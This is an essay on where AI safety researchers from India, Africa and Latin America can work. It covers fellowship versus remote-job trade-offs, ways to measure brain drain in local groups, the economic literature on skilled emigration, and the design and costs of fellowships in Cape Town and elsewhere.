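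A limited stay uproots people twice. They leave their friends at home, make new ones, and then leave those too. So do people who first move to a larger city in their own region and later to London. Three months away would disrupt very little for Lívia, but it would be harder for someone who had to give up a home or take a child out of school. Avoiding a second move is a good reason to prefer a program that leads directly to the place where the researcher wants to live, if such a program exists.

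### Sandhya chooses between Berkeley and a remote post

Suppose Sandhya gets two offers. One is a fellowship in Berkeley that lasts nine months, including an extension, after which she would need a job and a visa to stay. The other is a remote engineering role at a safety nonprofit, which pays $60,000 a year, far less than a job in California. All the amounts in this table are invented except her current salary of $45,000.

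| Per year | Job in Berkeley | Remote post | Ordinary job in Bengaluru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $200,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Tax | $65,000 | $14,000 | $9,000 |
| Rent | $40,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Other costs, including her mother's support | $25,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Left over | $70,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

She compares the two offers over three years. If she takes the fellowship, she spends nine months on it and three months waiting, and saves $25,000 in the first year. She then has a 50% chance of a job offer in Berkeley and, if she gets one, a 50% chance of a visa, which is within the range estimated earlier for a senior engineer in the H-1B lottery. Her chance of staying is therefore 25%. If she has to go home, she has a 50% chance of finding a remote safety job like the one she turned down. Otherwise she goes back to ordinary engineering.

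She also needs a way to compare the work itself. She counts a year of safety work in Berkeley as 1, a year of remote safety work as 0.6 and a year of ordinary engineering as 0. Let *j* be the chance of a job offer, *v* the chance of a visa, *s* the chance of a remote job if she goes home, and *r* the value of a remote year. Then:

- Fellowship: 0.75 + 2*jv* + 2(1 − *jv*)*sr* = 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.45 = 1.70
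- Remote post: 3*r* = 1.80

The remote post is slightly better for her research, but the fellowship is slightly better for her savings, with an average of $97,500 over the three years against $90,000. The higher average depends on the one case in four in which she stays in Berkeley and saves $165,000. In the other three she ends up with $85,000 or $65,000, less than she would have with the remote post. Someone who supports a parent might reasonably give those cases more weight.

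The research totals are so close that a change in one assumption can reverse the order.

| Assumption changed | Fellowship | Remote post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Visa chance is 39% | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| Visa chance is 64% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Visa chance is 90% | 1.98 | 1.80 |
| A remote year is worth 0.43 | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| A remote year is worth 0.95 | 1.96 | 2.85 |
| Chance of a remote job later is 20% | 1.43 | 1.80 |
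| Chance of a remote job later is 80% | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| The remote post ends after two years, with nothing to follow | 1.70 | 1.20 |

The visa lottery matters less than she might expect. At any of the odds estimated earlier (39% to 64%), the fellowship at best ties. It would be the better choice if she could count on an employer not subject to the lottery, such as a research nonprofit or a company in London, and her chance of a visa rose to 90%.

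The choice depends most on the value of a remote year. The fellowship is better if that value is below about 0.56, and the remote post is better if it is higher. Research supports figures on both sides of that threshold. Kahn and MacGarvie estimated a 57% loss, which gives a value of 0.43. Lin and colleagues found a small penalty for distant teams after adjusting for who was on them, which suggests a value near 0.95. Sandhya's situation seems closer to the second, because she would join an established team rather than build a research career alone. But she has never met that team, so she should not assume that distance would have almost no effect.

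Before she decides, she could do a few weeks of paid trial work to see whether the nonprofit includes remote staff when it chooses projects or only sends them tasks. She should also ask how long its funding lasts, since a post that ends after two years is much worse than the fellowship.

It may be most useful for her to ask the nonprofit whether she could start after the fellowship. If it promised to hold the post, her chance of a remote job after going home would rise to 100%. The fellowship would then score 2.15 and leave her with $105,000 on average, both higher than for the remote post. If the nonprofit needs someone now, she could take the post, see how much she learns while working remotely, and apply for the fellowship a year later.

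## Measuring whether a local community is losing its researchers

An organizer in Bengaluru or São Paulo who trains people for AI safety can't tell from the number who leave whether the hubs are draining the group. Some of those people will be back in a year, and others may still contribute to the group from abroad. The number also doesn't distinguish someone who left a safety job from someone who could never have found one at home.

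### From departures to losses

The simplest measure is *gross departures*, the number of people who moved away during some period. Subtracting *returns*, the people who have since moved back, gives the number still away. *Continued help from abroad* covers the mentoring, teaching, money and introductions that people give the group after they move, and is probably easiest to measure in hours. The hardest thing to measure is the counterfactual, the work the leavers would have done if they had stayed.

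Suppose a group has trained 40 people. Twelve moved abroad, and three of those have come back. Of the 12, seven would have had an AI safety job at home and five would not.

| Measure | Calculation | Loss | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross departures | 12 | 12 people | 30% |
| Departures minus returns | 12 − 3 | 9 people | 22.5% |
| Safety researchers missing at home, if none of the three returners does safety work | 7 − 0 | 7 people | 17.5% |
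| Safety researchers missing at home, if all three returners do safety work | 7 − 3 | 4 people | 10% |
| The same, minus help from abroad | 4 − 0.4 | 3.6 full-time researchers | 9% |

The country has four fewer safety researchers than it would have had (12 minus the three and the five) only if all three returners now work on AI safety at home. If they came back to jobs outside AI safety, it has seven fewer. The last row assumes that four of the nine people still abroad each give the group half a day a week, or 0.4 of a full-time job in total.

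These figures also leave out anyone who would take the jobs the seven left. If a university has money for one safety post and another graduate fills it, the country loses only the difference between what the two people would contribute. Someone who would have founded an organization is a bigger loss, because the jobs there are never created.

Sandhya, Tunde and Lívia would each count as one departure, but the effects at home would be very different. India would lose no current safety work if Sandhya moved to London, whereas Lagos would lose one of its few safety researchers if Tunde left. Lívia has no safety job to leave, but her reading group might not survive without her.

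The field can gain researchers even when a country loses them. If all 12 leavers now work on AI safety, wherever they live, the field has five more researchers than it would have had. The gain is smaller if they took places that other good applicants would have filled. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of the programs turn away nearly everyone who applies. A fellowship in Berkeley that loses a junior candidate can therefore usually find another, but a group in Nairobi may not be able to.

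### How emigration can add skills at home

Economists have studied brain drain for decades, mostly among doctors, nurses, engineers and scientists. Emigration directly removes skills from a community, but it also has several indirect effects that work in the opposite direction. The prospect of a job abroad can persuade people to train, and many of them never leave. Emigrants send money home, some of which pays for education. Some emigrants return with skills they couldn't have learned at home, and others share what they know with former colleagues.

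Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on skilled emigration for the journal *Science* in *Brain drain or brain gain?*. They concentrated on studies that could isolate the effects of emigration, because departures may be a symptom of a country's problems rather than their cause. Doctors might leave because the hospitals are already bad, for example. The review concludes that opportunities to migrate often increase the number of skilled people in the country of origin.

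The clearest example is nursing in the Philippines. The United States greatly increased the number of visas available to foreign nurses in 2000, then abruptly cut it in 2007. Abarcar and Theoharides (2021), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, compared provinces that had traditionally sent many nurses abroad with provinces that had sent few, before and after each change. The two opposite changes make the result more convincing, because an unrelated trend would have had to rise and fall at the same times to explain it.

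The number of nurses leaving the Philippines for the US rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2000 to about 7,000 in 2006, while enrollment in nursing degrees rose from 90,000 to more than 400,000. For each additional nurse who left, about nine more qualified in the Philippines. The published version by Abarcar and Theoharides (2024) gives the same ratio.

Batista and colleagues also report the raw totals for 2000 to 2006, when 26,835 nurses left for the US and 113,775 qualified. That is only about four newly qualified nurses for each one who left, but this ratio measures something different from the earlier one, because the totals include nurses who would have qualified anyway and stop before many of the students who enrolled in those years had graduated.

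The extra nurses passed the licensing exam at a lower rate, and most seem to have switched from other degrees, so other professions may have lost people. But the students who switched were more likely to graduate than they would have been otherwise, which raised the total number of graduates in the country.

India's experience with the H-1B visa is a closer parallel to AI safety. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024) uses exam records from 437 Indian colleges and career histories from LinkedIn to examine what happened when Congress changed the yearly limit on H-1B visas. It compares college departments that had many graduates in the US with departments that had few.

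Khanna and Morales estimate that doubling the limit raised enrollment by about 9% more in a department whose links to the US were one standard deviation stronger than another's. They also found that a 1% rise in the number of migrants to the US from one occupation in one region of India raised employment in that occupation and region by 0.56%.

Khanna and Morales then used a model of both economies to estimate what would have happened if half as many Indians had moved on H-1Bs between 1995 and 2010. India's IT output in 2010 was 25% higher with the full program than with half of it. But when they assumed that people could not change occupation in response, India lost from emigration in the model. The gain came from people who learned to program in the hope of leaving and from those who returned with new skills. The visa limit that makes Sandhya's plans so uncertain is therefore part of why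 India gained.

*International Migration*, a newer review by several of the same economists, describes two smaller countries. In Fiji, according to Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), growing discrimination led ethnic Indians to get more education, because skills were their main way to emigrate. The country gained 1.1 skilled workers for each one who left. In Nepal, after the British Army began to require education from its Gurkha recruits, eligible men completed over a year more of schooling on average. The great majority of those who got the extra education stayed in Nepal.

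### What people send back, and what their departure costs

A departure can also help the migrant's former collaborators. Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, used European patent records to follow inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States. After moving, they applied for 33% more patents a year than similar inventors who stayed. Their co-inventors at home applied for 16% more than the co-inventors of those who stayed.

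Prato also modeled a European tax cut for foreigners and returning migrants, just large enough to end the EU's net loss of inventors to the US. In the model, the cut raised European productivity growth by 3% over the first 25 years but lowered it by 3% in the long run, partly because less knowledge flowed back from the US. The long-run fall is only about 0.04 percentage points of growth a year, and it depends on the model's assumptions. Still, the result suggests that a policy can keep people and leave a place slightly worse off.

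Researchers who return can help their colleagues even more directly. Batista et al. cite a study of African scientists who trained in the US and went home. Their return led colleagues who had never left to publish 12% more, mainly through better access to knowledge and contacts. If Tunde spent two years in Britain and then took a post in Lagos, others at the university might benefit, although none of the scientists in the study worked in AI safety.

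The same review reports some clear losses. After workers in Eastern Europe gained the right to work elsewhere in the EU, labor costs at home rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, but the effect faded as firms adjusted. International collaboration by researchers in the new member countries also fell, because the people with foreign contacts moved away. In Italy, a large rise in emigration among young skilled people reduced the creation of new firms by 4.8%.

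### Why a small field may not gain

Most of this research covers large middle-income countries and professions with many thousands of members. In many countries, only a few dozen people may work on AI safety.

Yang and colleagues think a country probably gains from emigration only if people who train are unsure whether they will be able to leave, and the education system can expand when more people want to train. AI safety easily meets the first condition, since most fellowship applicants are rejected and many of the successful ones still need a visa.

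The second condition is much harder to meet. Private colleges in the Philippines quickly added nursing courses, but Abarcar and Theoharides note that universities in sub-Saharan Africa may not be able to expand in the same way. Online courses in AI safety can easily take more students, but mentors are already scarce. Most of the Filipino nurses who moved to the US were not running nursing schools, whereas the people who leave a local AI safety community are often the ones who would teach newcomers.

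The people who stay also need somewhere to use what they learned. India's new programmers could join a growing software industry, but someone in Nairobi who prepares for a safety job in London and doesn't get it may find no similar job nearby. They would probably take their machine learning skills to a bank or a software company, which would still give Kenya an engineer but might not help its AI safety group at all.

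Prato's result has a similar limit because it covers only people who had already worked together. A member who leaves after two years of joint research has colleagues back home to help, but someone who took an online course and attended three meetings probably does not.

Chance also has a large effect on small groups, so a national average is a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them. Suppose each organizer has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. A group with one organizer has about a 49% chance of losing that person within three years. A group with two has about a 24% chance of losing both in that time if they decide independently. Friends often make these decisions together, so the risk is probably higher.

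Recovery may also be too slow. Yang and colleagues describe the Spanish region of Galicia, where mass emigration to Latin America at first reduced literacy. Emigrants later paid for schools at home, and education improved over the following decades. An AI safety group that stops meeting for a year may lose its members to other interests before a recovery like that can happen.

### What organizers say about losing people

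Organizers have written about brain drain for years, mainly in online effective altruism discussions. A community builder in Hungary was less worried than most organizers outside the hubs seemed to be. The organizer thought many members would stay for personal reasons, and that those who left could still give online talks and advise newcomers. The organizer also felt it would be wrong to push members to stay or leave.

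An organizer in Edinburgh said the local group felt that Oxford was "taking" its best people, but eventually decided that this feeling was tribal. Members who stay talk about their work at monthly meetings, but the group hears little from those who leave, so it may underestimate what they achieve. In Brisbane, the organizer of an AI safety group openly told members that leaving for London or the Bay Area was reasonable, since Australia then had no AI safety organizations. The group was considering how to hand over responsibilities before members left, as university societies do when students graduate.

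All three writers were still involved with active groups when they wrote. A group that collapsed after its organizer left may have had nobody to write about it, so these accounts probably make the problem look smaller than it is.

A much angrier complaint came from the rationality community, a movement centered on the forum LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning and has long worried about AI. *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, a 2018 post by an organizer in Vancouver, argues that Berkeley was recruiting the strongest members of other groups faster than those groups could replace them. As funding for AI safety in Berkeley grew, Seattle's community lost at least half a dozen people in less than two years, including organizers, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for over a year.

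Seattle's group later recovered, largely by merging with the local effective altruism group. Melbourne's seems to have done well even after most of its core members left for the Bay Area, but the post calls this a lucky exception. The post also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who says New York's group collapsed for years, recovered, and then nearly lost its only meeting space when another two important members left.

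Vancouver is harder to classify. Canadians had trouble getting permission to live in the US, so fewer left. But those who had spent time in Berkeley came home discouraged, and several lost interest in the local group because they thought they could never reproduce what they had seen. A count of departures would have shown almost no drain there. A commenter replied that people in Berkeley had the same slump, and blamed the intense workshops many of them had attended.

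Four years later, the same organizer had changed their mind about much of this. *Changes in Community Dynamics* describes less resentment towards the Bay Area, partly because AI safety had come to seem more urgent. The organizer still warns that the hubs could run out of places to recruit from if too many groups lose their organizers at once.

The follow-up also gives a reason to expect some brain gain. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which funded local groups, advertised organizing them as good preparation for other jobs and said many former organizers had moved to other organizations. Some people may therefore start a group because it could lead to a job in a hub. If they run it for two years and train a successor before leaving, their city could be better off than if the hub jobs had never existed. Nobody seems to have asked organizers how much the prospect of such a job affected their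 decision to start.

One commenter in Philadelphia thought the city might lose little if its few ambitious people moved away, because they weren't doing much for less committed members. This could be true of many groups, and it is easy to check by asking newer members who has helped them.

The 2018 complaint is evidence that a hub can damage other groups for several years. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety today, because the groups were mostly in rich, English-speaking cities, their members had broader interests than AI, and the writer collected stories from people who were already unhappy. Indian and Nigerian groups face much stricter visa rules, which probably slow departures but could also cause the kind of discouragement seen in Vancouver.

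Organizations can leave too, and a survey that follows only individuals would miss this. Pivotal, which now runs its fellowship in London, began as a Swiss group. If its staff and fellows had stayed in Switzerland, the country might have kept a training program as well as a few researchers.

### What the count of 647 fellows can show

The count of fellowship alumni mentioned earlier is the closest thing to independent data. It covers 647 people from nine programs, about a third of them from MATS.

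The published results track moves between fellowships but don't include where people lived before a fellowship or where they live now, so readers can't tell how many Indians or Brazilians went home. The compiler shares the underlying data on request, and a researcher could probably add both locations from people's public profiles.

The sample would still be a problem, because everyone in it won a place at a competitive program, and many had already moved once to take it. A local group needs to know about everyone it trained, including those who were rejected everywhere or never applied. In the invented example, a dataset of successful fellows could cover only some of the 12, not the 40.

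The data help with deciding when to survey former fellows. About 20% of ERA's fellows did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS's. Across all nine programs, at least 13 people did fellowships both before and after the one counted. Somebody who spends ten weeks in Cambridge and then three months in London is away for much of a year without having emigrated. A survey six months after the first program would count that person as having left, while one taken two years later might find them back home.

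People who leave for a hub may also not end up working on safety. The compiler roughly estimated that 30 of the alumni, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. If a country's best safety student leaves and ends up making models more capable, the country loses a researcher without any gain to the safety field.

### What nobody has measured

No AI safety group in India, South Africa, Kenya, Brazil, Argentina or Mexico appears to have published how many of the people it trained have left, come back or found safety work at home. Such figures also appear to be unavailable for the rest of Africa and Latin America. Without these figures, it is impossible to say whether these communities are experiencing brain drain or brain gain, or which has the highest rate of departures.

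South Africa may be the easiest place to start measuring this. AI Safety South Africa led a fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* names the University of Cape Town among the partners and describes the project as proof that the city can host a world-class program. The organizers know who took part, so they could fairly easily find out where the fellows live and work one year and three years later.

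Even with good records, a local group will find it hard to estimate what would have happened if its researchers had stayed. Economists have done this using sudden changes in visa rules that affected thousands of people, and a local group will never have that many. But it can compare people with offers abroad who got a visa with those who were refused one. Refusals have little to do with someone's ability as a researcher, though they aren't random.

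### What a group should record

A group needs only a few questions, which it can put in a form that takes five minutes.

| What to record | When to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence and date of training | On joining | Gives the number of people trained and where they started |
| Country of residence now, and whether the move is temporary | Every year | Counts departures and returns |
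| Main job, and hours a week on AI safety | Every year | Separates safety researchers from people in ordinary jobs |
| What the person would do without the offer abroad | Before they hear the result | Gives an estimate of the counterfactual |
| Hours spent helping the group in the past three months | Every year | Measures help from abroad and lost help at home |
| Whether a possible job abroad was a reason for training | On joining | Tests for brain gain |
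| Who took over any role the person had in the group | When they leave | Shows whether the group can replace its organizers |

Asking applicants what they would do if rejected works best before they know the outcome. Someone already working in Berkeley may have come to believe that they never had any options at home. Asking early also lets the group check the answers. If ten applicants predict that they would find safety work at home if rejected, and only two of the rejected ones do, the group should trust later predictions less.

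Groups should try hardest to reach people who have stopped replying. Those who left on bad terms or gave up on AI safety are probably the least likely to answer, and leaving them out would make the results look too good. A group that gets answers from 25 of its 40 trainees should publish both numbers.

Even complete answers from one group would give an imprecise estimate. If 12 of 40 people leave, the long-run rate for similar people could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%. Ten groups with 400 trainees in total and the same average departure rate would narrow that range to about 26% to 35%. To combine their results, the groups would have to ask the same questions, agree on what counts as a safety job, and protect people's identities. In a country with 15 safety researchers, "one person in Canada whose visa expires in March" would identify that person, so it would be safer to publish only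 combined totals for several countries.

Lívia could set this up for her reading group in an afternoon, with a spreadsheet of a dozen rows. She should start with the two members who are applying to programs abroad and, before either hears back, ask what they would do if they stayed in São Paulo.

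## Running a program that people outside the hubs can join

An organizer who wants more people from India, Africa or Latin America in AI safety has to decide where they will work. A program can train them and place them with an employer in a hub, bring them together in a country that is easier to enter, or create research posts where they already live.

| Design | Who needs a visa | What the organizer needs first | What participants have afterwards |
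|---|---|---|---|
| Train people and place them in a hub | Nearly everyone | Partners that can sponsor visas | A chance of a job with the partner |
| Fellowship in a third country | Many of the foreigners, for a short stay | An office, local staff and mentors who will work by video | A finished project and a reference |
| Research posts at home | Almost nobody | A university or nonprofit that can employ people | A post, for as long as the money lasts |

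### Placing people in the hubs

Impact Academy, which runs fellowships for people from around the world, began with a program in India. In June 2024 its Indian offshoot, Axiom Futures, started a two-month pilot in Bengaluru. Fellows got a stipend, housing and a desk, worked on a technical project with mentors from safety organizations, and spent a paid week in London, the only part that required a visa. Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* announced an online course for the same summer, mainly for Indians at home and abroad.

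Axiom's research manager was also an engineer at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, so the fellows knew someone who could vouch for them to an employer in a hub.

Later in 2024 the parent organization, Impact Academy, opened a Global AI Safety Fellowship to people from any country. The fellowship offered three to six months of paid, in-person work with partners such as FAR.AI, the AI Security Institute, the London company Conjecture and CHAI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Impact Academy promised $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. Placements were "subject to visa", and fellows whose visas were late could work from shared offices in AI safety hubs. This would help an Indian fellow only if the office was in a country they could already enter.

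The schedule was also tight. The call, as reposted by Opportunities for Africans, lists a deadline of December 31, a selection process of four to six weeks and a start in February or March 2025. Someone who applied on the last day might have had only a few weeks to get a visa, although fellows could agree on a later start date with the partner.

Impact Academy does not appear to have published how many people it placed, where they went or what each placement cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether the design worked well or failed at the visa stage. An organizer who copies it should sign up partners that can sponsor visas before choosing fellows. CHAI's university can normally arrange a J-1 visa, and the AI Security Institute sponsors visas for technical staff, but a small nonprofit may be unable to do either.

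Condor Camp, a training camp in South Africa, taught 24 people in November 2024, and its organizers reported the results on Manifund. About eight participants applied for entry-level positions, including Impact Academy's and Anthropic's fellowships. All of them passed the first screening, but only about two reached the later stages. Six participants, possibly including some of those applicants, started AI safety groups at two South African universities, so the camp may have helped local organizing more than placement.

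### A fellowship in Cape Town

The nonprofit AI Safety South Africa ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship from January to April 2026. It accepted about one applicant in 100, compared with about one in 20 at MATS. The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the funders, lists fellows from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Since the 10 fellows came from eight countries, at most three were from South Africa and at most four were from Africa as a whole.

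Fellows got $3,000 a month, private housing, meals on workdays and help with travel. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing written by AI, says foreigners had to come on visitor visas. The program did not sponsor visas but helped with extensions. It reserved at least 30% of the places for South Africans.

The eight mentors the foundation names worked at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, and none was at an African institution. Research managers in Cape Town helped the fellows day to day. Local researchers also benefited somewhat from the visitors. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University held a workshop with AI Safety South Africa in March, while the fellows were in the country.

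The two fellows whose later work is best documented are Joseph Low and Oscar Duys. During the program they built Habermolt, a website where AI agents learn people's opinions and deliberate on their behalf. By July 2026 both were senior software engineers at Change.org, a petition website, according to their *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. Neither has a conventional AI safety job, although Habermolt fits the fellowship's aim of using AI to help people cooperate. Low might have done similar work anyway, since AI Safety South Africa's *ShockLab Seminar* describes him as a research engineer who already built tools for group decisions at another organization. The program had an impact report ready by early June, but two months is too short to learn much about careers.

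Another program, PIBBSS, has since planned a fellowship that is also in Cape Town, for about 20 people from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety. It offered the same $3,000 a month, with housing, meals and a return flight, and accepted applicants from all countries. Its previous round was in London, so its records could eventually show what fellows gain or lose by working in Cape Town instead.

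### Choosing the host country

A country suits a fellowship only if its entry rules let participants stay long enough and do what the program asks. Rwanda's free 30-day entry is long enough for a conference but too short for a three-month project. Cape Town is easier for many people to reach than Berkeley. Brazilians, for example, can normally enter South Africa for 90 days without a visa, though Indians and Nigerians need one.

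Holding a program outside the United States can open it to people who can't get American visas. The American travel ban covers Sudan, for example, so a Sudanese citizen could not have gone to Berkeley on a new J-1. But the Sudanese fellow may already have been living in South Africa, so organizers should ask how many of the people they accept need a visa before treating the final list of countries as proof that changing the location solves the visa problem.

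A program outside the hubs can still be hard for foreigners to join. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship offered no visa help for its 2026 round and set a higher bar for applicants from abroad. In Boston, CBAI requires fellows to already have a work permit.

Organizers also need a local lawyer's opinion on whether a visitor can accept a stipend. Much the same question arises for fellows in London, and being admitted at the border does not mean the stipend is allowed. Where visitors can stay for 90 days, a program of ten or eleven weeks would be safer than one of exactly three months, which leaves no room for a delayed flight or a closing event on day 91.

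Time zones matter if the mentors are elsewhere. In January, Cape Town is two hours ahead of London but seven ahead of Toronto and Boston, so people working 9 to 5 in Cape Town share only one working hour with mentors in those two North American cities. An African program could make meetings easier to schedule by recruiting more of its mentors in Europe.

If most applicants live in one large country, it is simplest to hold the program there. Sandhya could have joined the Bengaluru pilot without a visa, although she would still have needed two months off work. The new PIBBSS program would have suited Tunde well because it is meant mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Its three-month stipend would be more than three times his savings. Applications closed in July, so he would have to hope for another round.

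### Creating research posts at home

The University of Cape Town has a more permanent project, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. It launched the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance on September 28, 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). The center's *GCG Annual Report* describes a multi-year grant to set up the hub. The money comes from Canadian and British development agencies, so the project does not have to compete with other AI safety groups for the same donors.

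UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. An honours degree in South Africa usually takes one year after a bachelor's, so three-quarters of these students will soon need another place to study or work. The plans also include a course on technical AI safety, workshops on testing models and training in AI governance for African policymakers. The project concentrates on harms such as AI-made disinformation and abuse of women and girls, so a funder who cares mainly about loss of control over advanced AI may want to check how much of the research will address it.

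UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists targets of at least six publications, 20 trained researchers from seven countries, and influence on policy in two African countries. These targets hardly cover lasting jobs, so an organizer could meet all of them even if every graduate moved to London or took a job at a bank.

AI Safety South Africa may be a better model for creating jobs. By late 2025 it had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from the AI Security Institute for research on how to evaluate AI models, according to its fellowship's appeal on Manifund. A research grant like the institute's pays people in Cape Town to do work that a leading London employer wants. They can build a record with that employer without moving, and some may later prefer to stay. But the jobs may end with the grant, so a group would need a second client before it could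 safely offer permanent contracts.

### What each program costs

The Cape Town organizers put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends took 46% of the budget, housing 10%, research managers 9% and travel 5%. Most of the rest went to meals, a retreat, administration and a reserve.

| Program | Public figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Town, 3 months | $20,500 per fellow | The whole program |
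| Pivotal, London, 9 weeks | £10,500 to £12,500 or more per fellow | Stipend, housing and computing |
| MATS, 12 weeks | $19,200 per fellow | Stipend only |
| FLF, Bay Area, 12 weeks | $25,000 to $50,000 per fellow | Stipend only |
| ERA, Cambridge, summer 2024 | $1,015,101 in total | A grant for the program |

The London amounts are from Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, and the ERA figure is from Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance*. FLF is a foundation whose fellowship covers AI tools that help people reason. At the Cape Town price, the ERA grant would have paid for about 50 fellows.

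Stipend, housing and computing came to about $900 a week in Cape Town and roughly $1,500 to $1,800 at Pivotal, at $1.30 to the pound. Part of the saving is real, because rent and meals are cheaper in South Africa. But the Cape Town budget included only about $400 per fellow for computing, and a cloud company donated additional computing. The budget also included nothing for mentors, whose time was probably the program's scarcest resource. The $20,500 was an estimate made before the program began, when the organizers hoped for 12 to 15 fellows. With only 10 to share the fixed costs, the actual figure may have been higher.

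Established programs receive much larger grants. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records three grants to PIBBSS totaling about $1.69 million. At $20,500 per fellow, that would cover 82 fellows, more than the roughly 73 alumni PIBBSS reports from all its rounds since 2022, though the grants may also have paid for other things. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* describes a grant of about $1.65 million to a shared office in London, 14 times the general support that AI Safety South Africa received.

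A funder should care more about the cost of each additional researcher than the cost of each fellow. Suppose a London program costs $40,000 per fellow and 80% of its fellows work in AI safety a year later, the rate that *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found for nine programs. If 60% would have done so anyway, the program adds one researcher for every five fellows, so each additional researcher costs $200,000. Now suppose that 30% of the Cape Town fellows, at $20,500 each, go into the field, and 10% would have done so without the program. That program also adds one researcher for every five fellows, but each additional researcher costs $102,500. Apart from the 80% and the $20,500, these figures are invented, but they show why a funder should not reject a program just because its placement rate is low.

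### Local groups or a large online course

Organizers disagree about whether new local groups are worth funding. BlueDot Impact, which runs the best-known online courses on AI safety, taught about 2,500 people in 2024 and aimed for 10,000 in 2025. A newcomer in Lagos can take the same course as one in London, so funders often ask why they should pay for another course.

The main argument for online courses is that they scale. A large team can improve its course each time it runs, and the cost per student falls as enrollment grows. Some researchers add that most technical problems are the same everywhere, so a talented organizer should fill a gap in the field instead of copying BlueDot in another city. Funders also need much more time to assess ten groups for small grants than to assess one organization.

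Supporters of local groups reply that online courses miss people. In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course. It has acknowledged that it sometimes rejects promising people who write poor applications, which may happen more often to those writing in a second or third language. Some newcomers also trust a friend's reading group more than a website, and organizing a group teaches management, which the field needs. BlueDot grew out of a local group in Cambridge, and Pivotal grew out of one in Switzerland.

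Those success stories are weak evidence that a new group in Nairobi or Lima would succeed, because they leave out groups that closed and come from rich countries with strong universities nearby. Someone who has worked for a local group and as a BlueDot course facilitator expects the value of local groups to vary enormously by city. That seems right, so an average across all groups would be of little use to a funder.

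The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. BlueDot's leaders have encouraged others to start competing programs, and some of the strongest supporters of local groups still send most newcomers to BlueDot when there is no good group nearby. BlueDot has also become a funder. A guide on Manifund put its expected giving for 2026 at $11 million, compared with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

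Groups can also share a course and spend their time on the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, reports that AI Safety Collab taught more than 300 students with its free materials in the second quarter of 2025. Lívia could run her reading group this way for almost nothing. She would need a grant only for things a website can't provide, such as a desk for a full-time researcher or a trip to meet officials in Brasília.

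The same test applies to larger plans. ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* presents a six-person leadership team that hopes to start a network of African groups. The group lists MATS and Anthropic's fellowship among the programs it connects people to, but most Nigerians cannot currently join the fellowship or go to Berkeley for MATS. The group might help Tunde more by finding Yoruba speakers to check his test questions, which no online course will do for him.

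### How programs fail

The most common danger is that fellows finish a good project and have nowhere to continue it. At Condor Camp, the number of participants who saw funding as a barrier to entering the field rose from five to ten during the program, even though fewer worried about their lack of knowledge. They had probably learned how few paid positions there were. Pivotal says about 70% of its recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. Programs far from the hubs need something similar even more.

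An organizer could pay for extensions by accepting fewer people. The Cape Town budget allowed about $13,700 per fellow for stipend, housing, travel, meals and computing. Taking eight fellows instead of ten would free about $27,000, enough to pay two of them $3,000 a month for another four and a half months. Each fellow would have fewer colleagues to learn from, which the Cape Town organizers considered a serious risk when they had money for only six fellows.

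A program can also open without enough senior mentors. *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review* describes an early round where the organizer could not guarantee mentoring and looked for useful work that people could do without it. The organizer most wanted two fellows to study what the local community needed, but the applicants who proposed this mostly did so because the organizer had called it the top priority, and they had little enthusiasm or relevant experience. It would have been better to find the mentors first and base the number of fellows on the number of mentors.

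A program's founder may also leave. When one of Condor Camp's organizers left for other projects, the camp survived because its South African partners were already involved and took over more of the operations. A program is much more fragile if only one person has the donors' trust, the mentors' contact details and access to the bank account.

After a year, an organizer should be able to answer these questions:

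| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| What is every fellow doing now? | Nobody has heard from several of them |
| What are the applicants who just missed a place doing? | Much the same as the fellows |
| How many people could not come because of a visa? | The program recorded only those who arrived |
| Would each mentor work with the fellow again, or recommend them? | Most mentors barely remember the project |
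| How many paid safety posts exist locally that did not exist before? | None, and no application for one is pending |
| What did the program cost, including donated computing and mentors' time? | Only the stipends are known |
| Could someone else run the next round? | Only if the founder helps every week |

As with the MATS waiting list, the best comparison is with the applicants who just missed a place, and a short email a year later is enough to find out what they are doing. With groups this small, the result would still be rough. If five of the ten Cape Town fellows and three of the next ten applicants had safety jobs, the difference could easily be chance, but eight against two would be hard to dismiss. An organizer who finds no difference after two or three rounds should change the program or give the money to someone else.
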